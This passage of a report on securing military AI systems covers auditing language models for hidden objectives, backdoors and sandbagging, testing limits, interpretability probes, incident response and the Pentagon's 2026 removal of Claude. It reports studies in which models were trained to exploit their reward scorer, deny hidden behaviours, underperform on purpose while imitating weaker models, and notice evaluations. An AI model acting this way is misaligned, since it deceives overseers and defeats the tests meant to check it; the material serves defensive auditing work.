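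Even 7% is too high for the reconnaissance model, because its output can lead to an attack, so replacing the weights remains the safer response. Treatment is easier to defend as a temporary measure for a system that a person checks closely.

### Searching for a planted objective

TrojAI's detectors ran automatically, but Anthropic used human investigators in an exercise published in March 2025. Its researchers trained a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the automated system that scored its answers during training. Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to investigate the model.

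The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the objective, using a mix of questioning, analysis of the model's internal activity and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. Four teams and one model are a very small sample, but the result agrees with later work on secret loyalties by Lamerton and Roger, whose auditors found little by questioning a model unless they knew whom it favoured. An army that hires a red team should therefore give it the training data as well as access to the model.

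Human investigations are expensive to repeat every month, so researchers have tried to automate them. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI investigator working on the same model found the objective in 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%. An army could afford to run such a tool on every update, but a single run that found nothing would be very weak evidence that the model had no hidden objective.

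The UK AI Security Institute published a related exercise on sabotage in December 2025. One team trained five language models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify the underperforming models but could not do so reliably. Studying the outputs failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training sometimes restored the hidden ability, but it could also improve an honest model, which made the result hard to interpret.

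AuditBench, published in early 2026 by a group that included Anthropic researchers, extended this work to 56 language models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and had been trained not to admit it when asked directly. AI investigators' success rates varied widely with how the behaviour had been trained in. They did best with a tool that produced many varied prompts. Some techniques that worked well alone helped little when an investigator had to decide when to use them and interpret the results, so a red team's list of tools is a poor guide to how much it will find.

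In all of these exercises, the testers knew that someone might have altered the model. Staff who check one routine update after another have less reason to keep looking. The army can keep them alert, and measure how well they detect tampering, by having another team occasionally slip an altered copy into the queue on an isolated test network.

### Models that suspect a test

Output tests rely on a model behaving the same way in the test as it will in service, but many language models can now detect signs of an evaluation. During safety evaluations in 2025, for example, the output of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes included statements that it suspected a test.

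When a model suspects that it is being tested, its behaviour may not change, but testers can no longer easily tell whether good conduct would continue in ordinary use. They can reduce this problem by replaying real tasks, with real documents and the usual tools, instead of writing obviously artificial scenarios. They should also compare the test results with records of the model's conduct after deployment.

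The reconnaissance detector is too narrow to reason about whether it is being tested. A backdoor can still make it behave differently in service than in tests, because the trigger may be something that appears only on a battlefield.

### Inspecting internal activity

White-box inspection might avoid this difficulty, since a model that behaves well in a test may still contain traces of hidden behaviour. TrojAI's experiments with interpretability, the field that studies such traces, had mixed results.

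In one experiment, researchers used a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, such as references to quantity or to the past. They hoped a planted trigger would activate a distinct feature, but it did not do so clearly enough for them to conclude that the technique had isolated the backdoor.

In another, they trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to recognise when a backdoor in a language model was active. The signal usually appeared within the first few of the model's 32 layers, well before the model produced any output. The best probe for each backdoor had a median AUC of 0.993, though this figure is somewhat inflated because they chose the best layer after seeing the scores. More importantly, they needed examples of each trigger to train the probes, so an army could use a probe to watch for a backdoor it has already found,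 but not to find an unknown one.

Given these results, interpretability is not yet reliable enough for a defence ministry to use as a primary line of defence or as the deciding evidence. The ministry can use interpretability tools to choose what to examine next. For example, if the tools detect the concept of a foreign ministry inside a model while the model is summarising a supply report, a person should find out why.

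### Defence red-teaming

Published defence exercises have mostly tested for ordinary failures. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office ran a pilot with the non-profit Humane Intelligence and reported the results in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on two military medical tasks, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. They recorded over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

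The pilot benefited from testers who knew the work. A doctor reading a summary will notice a dangerous omission that a security engineer would miss, and an imagery analyst will notice when the reconnaissance model confuses two vehicles. But nobody had planted a backdoor, so the clinicians' 800 findings do not show how well such an exercise would detect one.

The US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme in 2025, SABER, that is closer to the problem. It aims to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems in realistic conditions, using methods that include data poisoning and physical markings. This would test whether an enemy could compromise a system, not whether someone already has. An army needs evidence on both, and should specify in the red team's contract which one the team will test.

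There is no agreed standard for how thorough red-teaming and inspection should be. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked possible security projects, placing specifications for top-tier AI red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh for importance. Some of the authors disclose that they work for a company that sells red-teaming, but the rankings came from the wider group of experts.

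Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises led by the US government, in which intelligence teams would test the security of AI companies' infrastructure and private security companies would try to poison frontier models. The exercises would show how well developers' defences withstand realistic attacks. An army can run a smaller version by asking a separate team to make several altered copies of its model and mixing them with clean ones. Testers would then try to identify the altered copies, and their success rate would be part of the evidence for accepting the model.

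The number of copies limits what such an exercise can show. If the testers find nine out of ten backdoors, their true success rate for backdoors of that kind could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%. The altered copies are also dangerous, so the army should keep them off operational networks, record each one and destroy them afterwards.

### What random tests can establish

Suppose testers want to rule out a failure that should never happen, such as the reconnaissance model marking an ambulance as a tank. They show it 3,000 pictures of ambulances, drawn at random from the conditions in which the army expects to use it, and it makes no such mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is

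(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

This holds only if the pictures are independent. Three thousand consecutive frames from one drone flight may show the same few vehicles, so they count as far fewer than 3,000 separate tests.

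The result also applies only to inputs like those tested. If a trigger appears in one picture per million, 3,000 random pictures have about a 0.3% chance of including it. In service, the trigger's frequency could be completely different because the attacker decides when to display it. A model can therefore have a measured failure rate below 0.1% and still contain a backdoor that activates whenever the attacker chooses.

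Testers can improve their chances of finding hidden behaviour by adding unusual pictures to the random ones, varying the weather, damage, paint and objects near the vehicles. The unusual pictures don't represent normal use, so testers should report those results separately from the results on random pictures.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better tests cannot solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. Let T be any test that runs in a feasible amount of time. The backdoor is undetectable if

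|Pr[T flags the altered model] − Pr[T flags an honestly trained model]|

is negligible, meaning too small for the tester to make use of.

Their first result covers testers who can only query the model. If secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can alter any classifier so that no feasible number of queries will find even one input where the altered version differs from the original.

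The second result covers testers who have the weights and the training data. It is narrower because it applies only to particular simple kinds of model, and it assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. The attacker must also control the training, including its random choices, which is another reason for the army to supply the random seed itself or repeat the fine-tuning.

Cryptographers widely believe the assumptions, but nobody has proved them. The theorem does not mean that every backdoor is undetectable. TrojAI's detectors found many, and an attacker who poisons a public dataset has much less control than the trainer in the proof. But if the assumption about signatures holds, the theorem rules out a general-purpose test that could certify any classifier as free of backdoors by querying it alone, and a supplier who claims to have such a test is wrong.

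It may sometimes be possible to remove hidden behaviour that cannot be detected. Reese and colleagues say other work by Goldwasser provided evidence that treating a possibly compromised model could be practical, and this helped move TrojAI towards removal in its last years. The language-model scores show that practical methods still need much improvement.

### What a buyer can say after a clean result

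A certificate that reads "no backdoors" claims more than any of these methods can support. For the reconnaissance model, the army's testers could defend a statement like this one, in which all the details are invented:

> We examined the model file with this hash over ten working days, with access to its weights, its base model and its fine-tuning pictures. We found no hidden behaviour. The same methods found nine of ten backdoors that another team had planted in similar models. In 3,000 independent pictures of ambulances from the expected operating area, the model never marked one as a tank, so it probably makes this error on fewer than 0.1% of such pictures. We did not test the model on pictures taken in snow, and we could not examine the base model's training data.

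The officer who decides on acceptance can use every part of this. The hash ties the result to one version, so next month's update needs its own statement. The nine out of ten indicates how effective the search was. The last sentence shows where the army has to rely on the supplier, restrict the model's use or pay for more testing.

The same statement may be enough to accept a model if an analyst checks its detections, but not if they go directly to a weapon.

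## Limiting the damage and recovering

A model can pass every check described so far and still contain hidden behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne argue that it may never be possible to be certain of an AI system's integrity. Before an army puts a model into service, it therefore has to assess how much harm the model could do if compromised, and how staff would manage without it.

### Limiting what a compromised model can do

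The reconnaissance model needs to read images and output bounding boxes, but it does not need access to the internet or other files, or the ability to send orders. New Zealand's NCSC and its partner agencies recommend giving AI software only the permissions its task requires. These limits make it harder for malicious code in the model's file to steal data or spread. They do not stop a model from ignoring certain tanks, because that requires no extra permission.

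Permissions matter more for language models that act as agents, and users tend to want broader ones. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a US official as saying they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil did not let staff build agents or use it inside their inboxes. Those restrictions slow people down, but they limit what a compromised model could read or do.

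Separate networks stop an intruder from spreading freely the way NotPetya did inside Maersk. The NCSC guidance also recommends a separate network for managing the equipment, with its own logins and audit records. But the reconnaissance model still has to receive pictures and send reports. An enemy can show a trigger to a drone's camera without touching any network, and separate networks don't stop the model's false reports from reaching headquarters.

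#### Independent cross-checks

A second detector can expose errors in the first if the two fail for different reasons. Suppose each misses 5% of tanks. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the same tank only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). Now suppose both came from the same base model, and a flaw in it makes both miss the same 2% of tanks. If the rest of their errors are unrelated, the share that both miss is

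0.02 + 0.98 × (0.03 ÷ 0.98)² ≈ 2.1%

This is more than eight times as high, although each detector looks as accurate as before. If the shared flaw is a backdoor, the attacker can make both detectors miss every tank that carries the trigger. Shared training pictures or a shared labelling company can have the same effect.

The army also needs a rule for when the two models disagree. Accepting a detection from either model protects against a backdoor that hides tanks, but not against one that makes an ambulance look like a tank. Requiring both models to agree protects against the false tank but not the hidden one. Sending every disagreement to a person covers both cases if there are enough analysts. If the models disagreed on 5% of 10,000 pictures a day, analysts would have 500 to examine, which at two minutes each is about 17 hours of work a day.

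Radar can be a better cross-check than a second camera model, since a painted marking that fools a camera will probably not change a radar echo. The analyst should see the radar result separately, because a model that combines camera and radar data may ignore the radar whenever the trigger appears. Enemies can still build decoys that deceive both sensors.

Using several models helps staff notice that one is wrong only if they give the same task to two of them. Emil Michael told reporters in September 2026 that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon now uses several, but he described them as suited to different missions. That gives the department alternatives if one fails, but does not by itself provide a cross-check.

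#### Human confirmation

A person who confirms each target needs enough time and information to disagree. In CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, retired US admiral Mark Montgomery said during the war with Iran that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day with a human still in the loop. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A large force can provide enough reviewers, but it has to plan for them.

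In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified the jet as a hostile missile. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and that Patriot training taught crews to trust the system. Nobody had tampered with the system, but a battery crew in the same position would be no better at catching an error planted by an attacker.

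Asking analysts to confirm the model's detections also catches only false alarms. An analyst can reject a box drawn around an ambulance, but if the model misses a tank, there is no box to review. Analysts should therefore also examine some of the pictures in which the model found nothing.

### What to do when someone suspects a model

The NCSC guidance advises organisations to maintain an incident response plan for their AI supply chain. For the reconnaissance model, the plan could have five steps.

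1. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff copy the weights, adapters, settings and logs, along with the pictures that caused concern, before anyone restarts or updates the system. If the supplier hosts the model, the army asks it to keep that exact version. The army has to set log retention in advance, as the missing M.E.Doc logs showed.
2. **Suspend use.** A named officer should be able to do this on reasonable suspicion, without proof of sabotage. The officer can first stop any use that leads directly to an attack and let analysts continue with closer checks. An enemy might also spread a false rumour to get a sound model switched off, so suspension must not leave the unit helpless.
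3. **Fall back.** The unit changes to an unrelated model or to manual work. Last month's version is a safe substitute only if it does not share the suspected cause, and a backdoor in the base model would be in every version. Units should practise working without the model, because analysts who never search pictures unaided will become slow at it.
4. **Trace every system that used the model.** The list includes compressed copies, models that learned from its output, and copies given to allies. A provenance record should make this a search rather than an investigation.
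5. **Review what the model produced.** Staff begin with output that still affects decisions, such as target lists and maps. They also remove the model's labels from training data, or the next model may learn the same error.

The last step, rechecking the pictures the detector has already processed, can take the longest. If it processed 10,000 a day for nine months, the army has about 2.7 million to recheck. It can run them through an unrelated model and give analysts only the ones on which the two models disagree. If that is 5% of them, analysts have 135,000 pictures to check. At two minutes each, that would take one person about two and a half years. Most of those pictures will be too old to matter, so the army can start with the recent ones.

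Code is harder to review because it keeps running after the model that wrote it is gone. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical case in which a widely used coding agent inserts subtle flaws into American software for nine months before anyone finds out. Nobody can tell the safe code from the rest, so companies and agencies have to rewrite all of it. An army could avoid the worst of this by recording which code each model wrote and who reviewed it. Reviewers could then concentrate on the code that controls logins, weapons or updates, instead of having to treat everything written in that period as suspect.

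### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

| | Known flaw in a program | Suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | Programmers can usually identify the faulty lines | Testers may know only which inputs cause the failure |
| Repair | Change those lines and issue a patch | Retrain the model or replace it |
| Checking the repair | Test the changed code and whatever depends on it | Test the whole model again, because retraining can change any of its behaviour |
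| Returning to an earlier version | Works if that version lacks the flaw | Works only if the cause came later |

The work this takes depends on where the fault began. If it began in the fine-tuning pictures, the contractor can remove them and fine-tune the same base model again, perhaps within days. If it began in the base model, the contractor and everyone else who built on that model need a different one.

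The NCSC guidance lists pruning, compression and further fine-tuning as ways to disrupt malicious changes in a model, though they often reduce performance somewhat. TrojAI's results showed that these methods cannot substitute for a new model.

This comparison is between a model and a simple flaw in code. Recovering from an intrusion is expensive in ordinary software too, as Maersk found after NotPetya.

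### Removing Claude from military systems

The Pentagon's 2026 order to remove Anthropic's products is the best public evidence of how hard it is to replace a model that a military already depends on. This is true whether or not the exclusion was justified, a question on which two federal courts reached different results. Before the order, *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (Axios, 2026) quoted a senior Pentagon official who expected disentangling the company to be "an enormous pain".

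The deadline moved twice. Most of the dates below come from memos that Breaking Defense obtained for *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces a six-month phase-out, which would end on 27 August |
| 6 March | A memo from the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allows 180 days, until 2 September |
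| 2 April | An almost identical memo restarts the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory tells contractors to report their use of Anthropic products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September |
| 10 September | Michael says about 90% of the classified work has moved to other models |
| 11 October | Palantir's technology chief says the replacement has already happened |

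#### What the order covered

The March memo applied to every Anthropic product on the department's systems and to contractors' work for the department. According to CBS News, the systems included those for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare, though Claude may not have been running on all of them. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that officials had to give priority to critical systems such as these. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for critical work with no viable alternative.

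Finding the products was itself a substantial task. Breaking Defense notes that software companies build on one another's products, so a user may not know that an application relies on Claude. The research laboratory gave its contractors about three weeks just to find and report what they used.

#### How far the removal got

In mid-March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By September, Michael said that Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest of the classified work would follow by the end of the month. He did not say what the 90% figure measured.

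Palantir's Shyam Sankar said that the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026). Palantir runs Maven and has an interest in saying so. Two weeks later, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement, but the news reports they cite for the Pentagon's difficulties date from March. Most classified work had therefore likely moved off Anthropic's AI within seven months. The evidence that the removal is complete, including among contractors, is much weaker.

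#### What it cost

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the total cost of replacing Claude. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, but that figure does not measure the replacement cost. The best account of the disruption is a Reuters report from March, carried by Air Force Times as *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Staff had gone back to doing some data searches by hand in Excel. Developers faced losing agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. Palantir had used Anthropic's coding tool to build parts of Maven and would have to rebuild some of the software.

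Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Maven changed models much faster than that. It is unclear from public accounts whether his estimate was too high for Maven or the Pentagon shortened the process. An army can avoid having to decide in an emergency whether to shorten certification by approving a second model in advance and regularly giving it real tasks.

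#### How a real compromise would differ

The Pentagon could keep using the old model while it prepared the new one, and Reuters' sources said that Claude remained in use in the war with Iran after the ban. An army that suspected a backdoor in its model would have to stop using it for important decisions immediately. A real compromise would also require a review of code the model had already written, and the public accounts do not mention any such review of Claude's code.

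But some of the delay came from staff who disagreed with the order. Some were slow to replace Claude because they were still building automated tasks with it, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. People would probably act faster on evidence of sabotage if their commanders showed them enough of it to convince them.

### Sharing warnings

An army that discovers a compromised model can protect every other user by warning them, much as an ally's warning led the United States to the bugged typewriters in Moscow. The NCSC guidance advises buyers to make sure suppliers report incidents as soon as they discover them, including incidents at the suppliers' own suppliers.

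Everyone in the supply chain has a reason not to disclose a problem. A supplier may lose sales or face a lawsuit. Boeing took about 20 months to tell the Navy about the used part in its patrol aircraft. A defence ministry that announces a flaw in its detector also tells the enemy how to hide tanks from it. An intelligence service might prefer to exploit a backdoor in a model that other countries use rather than report it, so allies cannot assume that a model is safe because no one has reported a problem.

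Contracts can make suppliers less likely to hide a compromise by setting a reporting deadline and treating suppliers that report promptly more leniently than those that conceal it. Governments can let companies report through a body that removes their names before passing on the warning.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend such a body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the US Department of Homeland Security. Developers of advanced models and national security agencies would use it to share information about threats. The White House's AI Action Plan had called for a similar centre in July 2025. It is unclear whether the centre has begun operating, so an army should confirm that it has before including it in a response plan. Even if it has, a small contractor that makes vehicle detectors or an allied defence ministry may not be eligible to join.

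Allies can agree on their own channel in the meantime. A first warning needs only the model's name and version, the file's hash, and how confident the sender is. The sender can leave out the trigger and the system where it was found. Recipients can search their registries for the hash and suspend the model while the sender decides how much more to release.
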